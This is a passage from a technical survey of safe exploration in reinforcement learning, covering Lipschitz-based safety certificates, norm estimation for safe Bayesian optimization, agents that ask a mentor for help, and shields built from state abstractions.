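| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
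| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate across functions was below the 1% that the algorithm was set to allow. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and 13.38% of runs on one function were unsafe. Doubling B from its correct value did not make the runs any safer, and it more than doubled the share that never started, which was already almost a third with the correct B.

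### Relying on L alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, admits a new option s' after measuring a value y at s if

y − E − L·d(s, s') ≥ 0,

where E is an upper bound on the measurement noise. The proof is short. Noise can't have raised y by more than E, so h(s) is at least y − E, and the basic step does the rest. If the rover's noise is at most 0.1 and h = 1, the reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The certified radius is then between 0.4 and 0.5 m.

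If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process only determines which safe option to try next, so a poor kernel or β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best safely reachable option. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some unusual cases, although they never observed this.

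Fiedler and colleagues computed L by evaluating each function on a fine grid and adding 10%. This is impossible for an unknown function, so LoSBO's clean record in the table doesn't show that engineers can supply L. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that L and the noise bound are usually unknown too, and that L is hard to estimate. They are right about estimating it from data, but L is a rate of change in physical units, which physics can sometimes limit, whereas the norm also depends on the kernel that someone chose.

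### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO replaces the guessed norm with an estimate that it updates during the search. A neural network proposes a value based on the norm of the fitted curve and on how densely the measurements cover the space. The algorithm then generates many random functions that agree with the measurements and computes their norms. It accepts the proposed value if that value exceeds the average of these norms by a margin for sampling error. Otherwise, it generates more functions and checks again. If the value is still too low, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor.

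Tokmak and colleagues prove that a value passing this test is at least the true norm with probability 1 − δ, assuming that the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such random functions. The theorem itself proves only the step from a finite average to the infinite one. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, measurements are few and the random functions are too smooth. In examples with a true norm of 1, the smallest value that passed the test was 5.71 after 5 measurements and 1.71 after 50. PACSBO tuned the controller of a real pendulum without a failure, but they leave a proof of safety to later work.

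In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give that proof for a successor algorithm. The algorithm ranks the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards some of the largest, and uses either the highest remaining norm or the neural network's proposal, whichever is larger. The proof assumes that the true norm is drawn from the same distribution as these norms. With the settings in their experiments, it guarantees with 99% confidence that a whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, which is a weak guarantee for a machine that can hurt someone.

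In a test on 200 functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice. However, Tokmak and colleagues built the test functions in much the same way as the random functions used for comparison, so the assumption was close to true. They write that meeting the assumption for a real system would require access to the distribution that h comes from. In six simulated control tasks, the algorithm stayed safe and improved performance every time. SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when given a low guess for the norm, for example by crashing a lunar lander. With a high guess, it mostly explored little or stopped early.

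Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm of h without using random functions. As exact measurements of h become denser, the smallest norm of any function that fits them rises towards the true norm. For certain kernels, theory links the speed of this rise to the smoothness of h. The method fits the rise on a series of ever finer grids and extrapolates it. In 15 of 16 one-dimensional cases where the true norm is known and finite, the version meant to give an upper bound matched or exceeded the true norm. In the other case, it fell short by about 0.002%.

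This method needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, up to 513 points in one dimension, and every point must be safe to measure. These requirements are realistic when engineers want to replace a slow control program with a fast approximation, because they can run the slow program offline as often as they like. The method doesn't help a rover that must stay out of a crater, because the rover can't safely take measurements there. Wenzel and colleagues also describe the method as partly heuristic, since the theory concerns the limit of ever denser grids.

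### Contact, ledges and other jumps

Some safety functions have no finite L because their value jumps. Whether h jumps at a ledge depends on what it measures. If h = 2x − v, the robot's margin shrinks gradually as it approaches the edge. If the robot has only a downward-facing sensor, and h is 5 cm minus the drop beneath the sensor, h falls abruptly when the sensor passes the edge.

Stiff contact can also make the certified radius very small. Suppose a gripper must not press on a table with more than 5 newtons, and the table pushes back with 10,000 newtons per metre of travel. If the safety margin h is 5 minus the force in newtons, its Lipschitz constant L is 10,000 per metre. The certified radius, h/L, is then half a millimetre even when the gripper is a metre above the table.

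The steep part often lies just outside the region that is safe to test. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. Starting from a distance of 1, after 100,000 steps the distance is about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. Trials with a below 1 reveal little about what happens when a is above 1. Their algorithm estimates the norm separately in small regions around past trials. This keeps steep slopes elsewhere from raising the estimates, but it can't detect a steep slope just beyond those trials.

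Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, propose ignoring slopes at small scales. They work with expected reward, which often jumps where reaching a goal takes one more step, but the definition also applies to h. Their constant L_α is the largest value of |h(s) − h(s')| / d(s, s') over pairs of states at least α apart. For such pairs, the basic step works with L_α in place of L. If s' is closer than α, the bound takes a detour through a third state that lies α beyond s'. Going out costs at most L_α·(d + α) and coming back costs at most L_α·α, so

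h(s') ≥ h(s) − L_α·(d(s, s') + 2α).

On a long floor where h drops by 0.1 at a small edge every half metre, L is infinite, so the ordinary test certifies nothing. With α = 0.5 m, L_α is 0.4 per metre, because two points just over half a metre apart can have two edges between them. From a spot where h = 1, the lowest bound on h within half a metre is 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4, and the certificate extends to 2.5 m.

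The method fails for larger jumps. If h is 1 everywhere before a ledge and −1 everywhere past it, L_α is at least 2/α, and the bound subtracts at least 4 from h at any untested state within α. For any h, the amount subtracted within α is at least the size of the largest jump.

Gottesman and colleagues state that sampling at intervals of about α is enough to put an upper limit on L_α, but the engineers also need a limit on how far h can change between samples. A hidden crack 1.5 deep raises L_α to about 1.5/α, however narrow it is. If the engineers know only that h stays within a range R, they can conclude that L_α is at most R/α. With that value, the bound subtracts at least 2R within α and more than R beyond it, so it certifies nothing.

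A limit on L_α can also be derived from how the agent moves. If the agent can always get from one state to a nearby one in a few steps, the two states' expected rewards can't differ by much, because an agent in the worse state can go to the better one. A ledge breaks this assumption, because a robot that has fallen off can't drive back up.

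## Can distance from past experience tell an agent when to ask for help?

Safe-exploration algorithms measure h at the states they visit, but for many machines nobody can measure it. A surgical robot can observe that a patient survived a cut, but not that the cut had a 3% chance of killing them. An agent in this position can ask someone who knows what to do, and it can use distance from past experience to decide when.

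### A mentor instead of measurements

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid *catastrophes*, meaning irreparable errors such as a car crash. At each of T time steps, the agent observes a state s, then either chooses an action itself or asks a *mentor*, such as a human supervisor, and does what the mentor would do.

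Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps gives the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's answers.

An agent needs some outside help to avoid irreversible mistakes. Suppose one of two buttons leads to a good outcome forever and the other leads to a bad one forever. An agent that has pressed neither can't tell which is which.

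Plaut and colleagues want the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the mentor. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

### Local generalization

To stop asking, the agent must use what it learned in one state when it is in another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar state costs at most L times the distance between the states. If m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, then for any two states

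|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s'))| ≤ L·d(s, s').

Suppose the mentor of the robot near the ledge drives on at 1.1 metres from the edge but stops at 0.9 metres. If the robot copies the action from 1.1 metres and drives on at 0.9 metres, its chance of staying on the floor might drop from 100% to 98%. The states are 0.2 metres apart, so L must be at least 0.1 per metre.

Lipschitz continuity of μ limits how much the safety of one action differs between two states. Local generalization limits how much the safety of two actions differs in one state. In general, neither implies the other:

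- **A jump in danger that the mentor can't avoid.** Suppose that on an oily patch the robot has a 10% chance of sliding off the ledge, whatever it does. Then μ jumps at the edge of the patch and has no Lipschitz constant. If the mentor stops on both sides of that edge, copying the action across it costs nothing, so local generalization still holds there.
- **An erratic mentor.** Suppose μ changes slowly from state to state, but the mentor switches between a safe action and a dangerous one for no reason. Copying an action from a neighbouring state can then change the risk a lot.

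If the mentor always takes the safest action, Lipschitz continuity with constant L implies local generalization with constant 2L. Let m(s) and m(s') be the mentor's actions in s and s'. By Lipschitz continuity, the safety of each action differs by at most L·d(s, s') between the two situations. Since m(s') is at least as safe as m(s) in s', it is at most 2L·d(s, s') less safe than m(s) in s.

Local generalization only applies near situations where the mentor's action changes, and there it requires both actions to be almost equally safe. This is plausible for a robot that slows down somewhere before a ledge. The assumption fails for a car at a traffic light if the distance measure treats red and green as nearly the same, because driving on is safe at green and dangerous at red.

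### How the agent decides whether to ask

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a newer version of the algorithm. At each step it does the following:

1. **Propose an action.** A learned policy, which tries to predict the mentor, proposes an action for the current state.
2. **Find the nearest precedent.** The agent looks through the states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar. It considers only those in which the mentor took the proposed action, and finds the nearest.
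3. **Act or ask.** If that state is within ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the state and the action.

The agent also asks the mentor for help at random times, on average k times over the whole run, and uses the answers to train its policy. In one version, it keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and after each random query it lowers the weights of the policies that predicted the wrong action.

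The precedent must involve the same action the agent proposes, because a nearby state in which the mentor stopped is no evidence that driving on is safe. If a matching precedent s' lies within ε of the current state, the proposed action is m(s'), the mentor's action in s'. By local generalization, this action is at most L·ε less safe than what the mentor would do in the current state. With L = 0.1 per metre and ε = 0.2 metres, the difference is at most 2 percentage points.

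If each mistake carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, an agent with a perfect mentor could have only a 36% chance of having avoided catastrophe after 50 mistakes. The total extra risk is at most L·ε times the expected number of mistakes, so the agent also needs a policy that makes few of them.

A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but requires more queries. The distance test triggers a number of queries that grows roughly with the number of actions times (D/ε)ⁿ, where D is the largest distance between states the agent meets and n is the number of dimensions. Halving ε can multiply this number by 4 if the state has two dimensions, such as position and speed, and by 1,024 if it has ten.

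The algorithm runs without knowing L, and the extra risk approaches zero as T grows, whatever L is. But engineers still need L to know the risk of a particular run. If L is 5 per metre instead of 0.1, the same ε of 0.2 metres allows a single mistake to add 100 percentage points of risk, so the bound rules nothing out.

### Why distance alone is not enough

The guarantee requires the agent to know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*. For two actions, this is the largest number of states on which the set contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the states are partly random, so that an adversary can't place each one exactly. Otherwise, the proof uses a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force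 on the best possible learner.

The 2024 paper proves that without any such restriction on the mentor, local generalization does not help enough. Its proof divides a line of length 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is perfectly safe only at the ends of the section, and in the middle its risk rises to L divided by twice the number of sections. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

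Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent visits a million random points but asks the mentor for help only 1,000 times. The agent never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With a million sections, each mistake would add so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least about a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues choose the number of sections to prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm whose share of queries approaches zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows. This holds even if the algorithm knows L and all the states in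 advance.

A second theorem still assumes a simple mentor but drops local generalization. The mentor takes one action inside a single short interval and the other action everywhere else. Any action that differs from the mentor's is immediately fatal. With the same numbers as before, the agent has at most a 10% chance of asking inside the interval, but about 100 of its million states will fall there. It therefore has about a 90% chance of making a fatal mistake. Local generalization rules out this case because it doesn't allow the safety of two actions to differ sharply right where the mentor switches between them.

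With both restrictions in place, the guarantee can be useful. The 2024 paper includes an algorithm for states on a line, where the mentor's action changes only a few times. The algorithm divides the line into short stretches, and the agent asks the mentor once in each. When the agent has used a stretch often enough, the algorithm splits it in half, and each half then needs its own query.

Suppose the line has length 1, L is 1, and the mentor drives on in states up to some point and stops in states beyond it. Over a million steps, starting with stretches of length 1/10,000, the agent asks for help at most 50,000 times, and its risk of catastrophe is at most 4 percentage points higher than the mentor's. These bounds hold for any order of states, even if an adversary chooses them.

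### The price of more dimensions

The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn rewards, in environments where an action can permanently change which states are reachable. *Regret* here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and then act separately. This penalizes the agent for reaching a bad state. Many other definitions measure only how well the agent acts from the states it reaches, so a car that has crashed could count as performing perfectly.

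For rewards, local generalization means that copying the mentor's action from s' to s changes the probability of any set of next states by at most L·d(s, s'). Reaching a different state can reduce the reward at every remaining step, so the loss of reward can be up to about T times the total extra risk. The extra risk must therefore shrink as T grows.

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The bounds on regret and on the number of queries then both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Because this exponent is below 1, the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero, but extremely slowly in high dimensions. The table ignores constants.

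| Dimensions n | Threshold ε for a million steps | Queries in a million steps | Steps before the agent asks only one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.87 | 934,000 | 10²⁰² |

At n = 100, an agent that asked at every step would need only 7% more queries and would have no regret. The regret bound also contains a factor of L·log T. For a million steps, log T is about 14, so even if L is 1, the bound at n = 1 rises from 32,000 to about 440,000, out of a highest possible total reward of a million.

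Plaut and colleagues attribute the exponent to the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space. Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which every error is recoverable, so it isn't specific to irreversible errors. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of earlier examples so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

### Does the agent need to know the encoding?

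The distance d depends on how the engineers encode a state as a list of numbers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps above 3 mm, local generalization may fail for an encoding that records size as a single number. They respond that a better encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar, and that the agent doesn't need this encoding itself, only a way to compute the distance from a new state to the nearest stored one.

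This requirement can be hard to meet. Suppose a doctor leaves 3 mm spots alone and removes 3.1 mm spots, and leaving a 3.1 mm spot alone raises the risk of serious harm by 50 percentage points. With L = 1, the distance between the two spots must be at least 0.5, but a program that compares sizes in millimetres gives a distance of 0.1. If ε is 0.2 and the learned policy proposes leaving the larger spot alone, the agent does so without asking. This raises the risk by 50 points, although the guarantee allows at most 20. To give the right distance, the program would need to include the change in treatment at 3 mm, which the agent was supposed to learn from the doctor.

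Computing only the nearest distance doesn't save much work either. When the agent has stored just one state for the proposed action, the nearest distance is the distance from the current state to that one. A program that always computes the nearest distance correctly can therefore compute the distance between any two states.

According to the 2024 paper, a suitable encoding only needs to exist. One always does, because we can define the distance as 0 when the mentor would take the same action in both states and 1 otherwise. This pseudometric satisfies local generalization with L = 1, but computing it requires knowing the mentor's action in the new state, so it is circular in the same way as the distance |h(s) − h(s')|.

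Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that relying on perfect distances is like requiring a perfect *out-of-distribution detector*, a program that recognizes inputs unlike previous ones. They describe building such a detector as a major open problem. Many existing detectors compare embeddings, which may place a dangerous situation close to a safe one.

### Tests of when to ask

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 ways for an agent to decide when to hand control to an expert, including novelty detectors. The agent first masters a set of training tasks alone, then faces changed tasks in which it can let an expert take over but is penalized for doing so. The 19 simulated environments include grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks.

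An engineer using a detector must choose a threshold like ε before seeing the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulate this situation with agents they already have. They train a weak agent on only a few tasks, use the fully trained agent as the expert, and keep the settings that work best for this pair.

No method was consistently best in a comparison of more than 2,600 policies. All methods fell well short of policies trained with access to the expert and the new tasks, which shows that recognizing when to ask is difficult even in simulated worlds. The scores measure reward minus a penalty for using help, so they don't show whether local generalization held.

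The right penalty for asking for help also varies. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) therefore compares ways of measuring uncertainty in a video game without fixing a penalty. It reports performance against the share of steps on which the agent asks for help, so that engineers can choose their own balance between the two.

### Asking for help without a metric

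An agent can also decide when to ask for help by considering which worlds it might be in. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It selects worlds from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among those worlds. It asks a mentor for help if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than this worst case, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

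Take an event that has never happened, such as the robot going over the ledge. Alongside the true world, the list contains a variant in which all rewards are zero forever once the event has happened. Until then, the two worlds predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can rule out the variant. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the variant on its list and avoids the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent itself is the first to cause the event is at most

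(1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the starting probability of the true world and c is the variant's starting probability divided by w. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, or even be able to recognize it. The mentor may still cause it.

This approach requires the list to contain the true world and the mentor's policy, and the agent must update an enormous number of probabilities. Cohen and Hutter say that this is feasible only for very simple lists. They also prove that the probability of asking approaches zero, but not how fast. Another problem is that w may be tiny. If w is one in a million and c is 1, β must be 99.999999% to limit the risk to 1%. The starting probabilities play a role similar to a kernel or a metric. If they make the variant very improbable, the agent may treat the new event as safe.

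*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a bound on the number of queries, but only for finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor. The agent takes an action only if the advisor has some chance of taking it in that state under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

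The advisor must never enter a *trap*, a state that destroys value in the long run, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. The agent can then learn to act almost optimally, even if the advisor rarely does. The number of delegations grows roughly with the fourth root of the planning horizon, which would be about 32 for a million steps, ignoring constants. But the bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, and a complicated environment could require a very long list of hypotheses to include the true one. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice, so they rely on a distance metric, even though this weakens their guarantee as the number of dimensions grows.

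A related agent, Mentee, asks for help when it expects to learn a lot from its mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and three agents that explored by themselves, and it asked on about 6.7% of steps. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts, but Cohen and colleagues don't claim that it is safe overall, because it may still generalize badly and destroy itself when it acts alone.

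*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tests a much simpler approach for agents based on large language models. Twelve models were instructed to quit a task when they lacked confidence. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The models had no stored precedents, threshold ε or list of possible worlds. The improvement therefore depends on how well each model judges its own confidence, and no theorem limits the harm when it is confident and wrong.

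## When may a shield treat different states as the same?

If engineers have a model of where each action leads, they can work out which actions are safe before the system runs. A shield then blocks the others. A realistic model usually has too many states to check one by one, so engineers group the states and compute one set of safe actions for each group. The guarantee holds only if those actions are safe in every state in the group.

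### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield for a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A learning agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The shield comes from four steps:

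1. **Write a safety specification.** Here, it consists of the rules about the water level and the valve.
2. **Build an abstraction.** This simpler model contains the limits on the flows. It leaves out how much energy the heater uses, which has no effect on whether the tank overflows.
3. **Solve a game.** The agent chooses an action, and the environment answers with any behaviour that the abstraction permits. The agent loses if the specification is ever broken. The *winning region* is the set of positions from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
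4. **List the allowed actions.** In each position, the shield allows exactly those actions that stay in the winning region for every possible answer.

The resulting shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and none can flow out. The level reaches at most 99 litres if the valve opens at 93, but it could reach 100 if the valve opens at 94.

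*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find the winning region by working backwards. The computer starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state in which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever the agent does. It repeats this until nothing changes. The paper calls the added states *dangerous*. Nothing has gone wrong in them yet, but the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding an unsafe state.

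The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, during and after training, but only if the real environment behaves as the abstraction permits. For example, if 3 litres per second can flow into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102.

### A group is only as safe as its worst state

An abstraction is *sound* if it includes every behaviour of the real system. Suppose we divide the states into the cells of a grid. The abstraction includes a move from cell C to cell C' under action a if a can take some state in C to some state in C'. The shield allows a in C only if every such C' is in the winning region. An allowed action is therefore safe from every state in C.

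The robot near the ledge is driving towards the edge at one metre per second. Every tenth of a second it either drives on, which takes it 10 cm further, or brakes, which stops it after another 50 cm and ends the run. It can still stop in time if it is at least 50 cm from the edge, so driving on is safe at 60 cm or more.

Now suppose the cells are 0.4 metres wide, and one runs from 0.4 to 0.8 metres. Braking fails between 0.4 and 0.5 metres but works in the other three quarters of the cell. The shield receives only the robot's cell, not its position within the cell, so it must treat the whole cell as dangerous. It must also forbid driving on in the next cell, from 0.8 to 1.2 metres, because a robot at 0.85 metres would enter the dangerous cell. The robot therefore has to brake twice as far from the edge as necessary.

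| Cell width | Cell containing the 0.5 m boundary | Driving on allowed from | Cells for 10 m of floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.4 to 0.8 m | 1.2 m | 25 |
| 0.2 m | 0.4 to 0.6 m | 0.8 m | 50 |
| 0.1 m | none, as a cell starts at 0.5 m | 0.6 m | 100 |

Checking only the centre of the widest cell, at 0.6 metres, would be a mistake. Braking works there, and driving on takes the robot to 0.5 metres, which is in the same cell. The shield would then allow driving on anywhere in the cell, but a robot that drove on from 0.45 metres could no longer stop in time.

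Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells if the state has one variable, such as position. It multiplies the number by 4 with two variables, such as position and speed, and by 64 with six. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) computes shields for a player who has to keep a ball bouncing, where the state is the ball's height and velocity. Reducing the cell width from 0.02 to 0.01 increased the computing time from 1 minute 50 seconds to 16 minutes 49 seconds.

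### Simulation and bisimulation

A *simulation relation* makes soundness precise. It links each real state to a group in such a way that two conditions hold:

- An unsafe state is linked only to a group marked unsafe.
- If action a can take state s to s', then a can also take the group linked to s to a group linked to s'.

Every real sequence of moves then has a counterpart in the abstraction. If the abstraction contains no route to an unsafe group under the shield, the real system has no route to an unsafe state. The abstraction may contain routes that the real system lacks. These make the shield stricter, as with the wide cells, but no less safe.

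A *bisimulation* requires states to match in both directions. Two states are bisimilar if both are safe or both are unsafe, and for every move from either state, the other has a move under the same action that leads to a bisimilar state. Grouping bisimilar states loses nothing, because whatever is safe from one is safe from all.

The 10 cm cells give the exact answer for the robot because each one happens to be a group of bisimilar states. At 0.50 and 0.59 metres, braking works now but will fail after one more step. At 0.60 metres, the robot can take one more step and still brake in time. So the states at 0.50 and 0.59 metres are bisimilar, but those at 0.59 and 0.60 metres are not, even though they are closer together. Moving the robot 50 metres along a straight ledge, at the same distance from the edge, also gives a bisimilar state.

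Bisimulation is a yes-or-no relation, and two states can be arbitrarily close geometrically without being bisimilar. It needs no Lipschitz constant, but it does need a model of where every action leads from every state, whereas the certified radius h/L needs only a measurement and L. Approximate versions of bisimulation tolerate small differences between states, but they need a distance to measure those differences.

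### Changing the coordinates

A grid works badly when the system moves at an angle to its lines. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles an obstacle and never hits it. On a grid of 4 × 4 square cells, a cell is marked unsafe if any state in it moves next into an unsafe cell, and the marking spreads until all 16 cells are unsafe. The point's distance from the centre never changes, so if the grid instead uses angle and distance as its axes, no safe cell leads to an unsafe one and the marking doesn't spread.

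Brorholt and colleagues used the same idea for three simulated systems. They again used angle and distance for a satellite that must avoid several obstacles, and they replaced height with energy for the bouncing ball. They knew of no convenient quantity for the third system, a pole balanced on a moving cart, so they ran the backward computation for three steps on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the boundaries it produced, and measured the pole's rotation speed relative to that curve.

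| System | Cells, original coordinates | Cells, new coordinates | Computing time, original | Computing time, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

They chose the grid sizes by eye so that the two shields for each system looked similar, and neither shield allows everything that the other does. But the agents also did better with the new shields. The satellite, which earned rewards for reaching target areas, scored 1.50 with the new shield, 0.79 with the original and 1.12 with none.

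Changing the coordinates changes which of the ball's states count as similar, because the new coordinates group states partly by where the ball is heading. A one-kilogram ball that rises past 3.2 metres at 6 metres per second will pass 4.2 metres at about 4 metres per second. These two states are far apart in height and velocity but have the same energy, because they belong to the same flight. If the ball rises past 3.2 metres at only 4 metres per second, it has about 10 joules less energy and will not climb as high.

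Grouping states by energy alone could put a ball at 4.2 metres with one at 3.2, although the player can hit the ball only at 4 metres or higher. Brorholt and colleagues therefore kept velocity as the second coordinate, since energy and velocity together determine height. When they used height instead, every cell became unsafe. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, so each cell contained both rising and falling balls.

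That failure was harmless because, as Brorholt and colleagues prove, the shield is sound for any change of coordinates, as long as the computation covers every original state that belongs to a cell. Poor coordinates put states with different futures into the same cell, so the shield has to forbid more actions. A poorly chosen distance can make the certified radius h/L cover unsafe states. Poor coordinates don't create this risk, because the shield's computation checks what the states in a cell do instead of assuming that they behave alike.

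### What happens when software checks only samples

For systems like the bouncing ball, checking every state in a cell takes a very long time. A method that guarantees full coverage took 41 hours, while the 2023 paper's sampling method, which simulates from a limited number of states in each cell, took 19 minutes. Brorholt and colleagues write that with the sampling method "hard safety guarantees are out of reach". Soundness requires only that the abstraction include every move the real system can make, and simulation can miss some. They found an unsafe run under a shield computed from too few samples, but shields computed from a moderate number passed their statistical tests.

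*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates this method. The tool spreads the sampled states evenly over each cell, and the user can repeat each simulation to catch rare random outcomes. To save time, the user can also leave variables out of the grid, and the tool then gives each one the same fixed value in every simulation. This is fine for a running total of costs, or for a clock that is always zero when the agent acts. If an omitted variable affects safety, the shield can be unsound, because the tool never simulates that variable's other values.

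That differs from the ball described by energy and height, where the sign of the velocity was missing but the computation covered both signs. Leaving out a variable is safe if the shield allows for every value that variable could have.

The tool also merges neighbouring cells in which the shield allows the same actions, so the shield takes much less space to store. This notion of similarity is available only after the shield has been computed, so it can't reduce the work of computing the shield.

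### When some risk is acceptable

In many environments, every action carries some risk. A drone in gusty wind always has some chance of hitting a building, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe would ground it. Engineers can instead require that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stay below a limit.

Koenighofer and colleagues describe a shield that allows an action if the agent could still keep the risk within a set limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. They point out that an agent can exploit this repeatedly. Suppose the limit is 10% and each shortcut carries a 6% chance of a crash. The shield allows each shortcut on its own, but an agent that takes four has a 22% chance of crashing.

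*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are environments in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose chance sends a robot into a left or a right corridor with equal probability. In each corridor one action is harmless and the other always causes a crash, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A robot that would crash only in the left corridor meets the limit, and so does one that would crash only in the right. A shield that leaves both robots alone must allow the crashing action in both corridors, so it can't stop a robot that takes that action in either corridor and therefore always crashes. The shield has information only about the corridor the robot is in, not about what the robot would have done in the other.

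A shield may need to treat the same state differently depending on how the agent reached it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a *risk budget* q to the state, which is how much probability of reaching an unsafe state the agent is still allowed. A drone with 10% left and a drone with 2% left are then in different states, even if both are over the same street.

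With each action, the agent also chooses a budget q(s') for every possible next state s'. If P(s') is the probability of reaching s', the budgets must satisfy

Σ P(s')·q(s') ≤ q,

and each q(s') must be at least the smallest risk that is achievable from s'. In the corridor example, the robot can give the left corridor a budget of 100% and the right one 0%, or the reverse, since both average 50%. Because the robot commits to a split in advance, the shield no longer has to guess what it would do in the other corridor.

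Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state never exceeds the starting budget, in training or in use. The proof requires the exact probabilities of all moves that matter for safety and an upper bound on the smallest achievable risk. The standard algorithm approaches that risk from below and would give too low a number if stopped early, so they use newer algorithms that bound it from above.

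Heck and colleagues instead build shields from records of what an agent has done. Starting from a strict shield, they add one recorded choice at a time and keep it only if the worst agent the shield would allow still meets the risk limit. In a simulated delivery task with a limit of 20%, a drone with no shield had a 24% chance of crashing. An older type of shield, based on how much each action raises the risk, changed nothing. A shield that required certainty removed the risk but allowed only 21% of the drone's choices. The new shield allowed 66% and kept the risk at 20%. Like the risk budget, it depends on the model's probabilities being correct.

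### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

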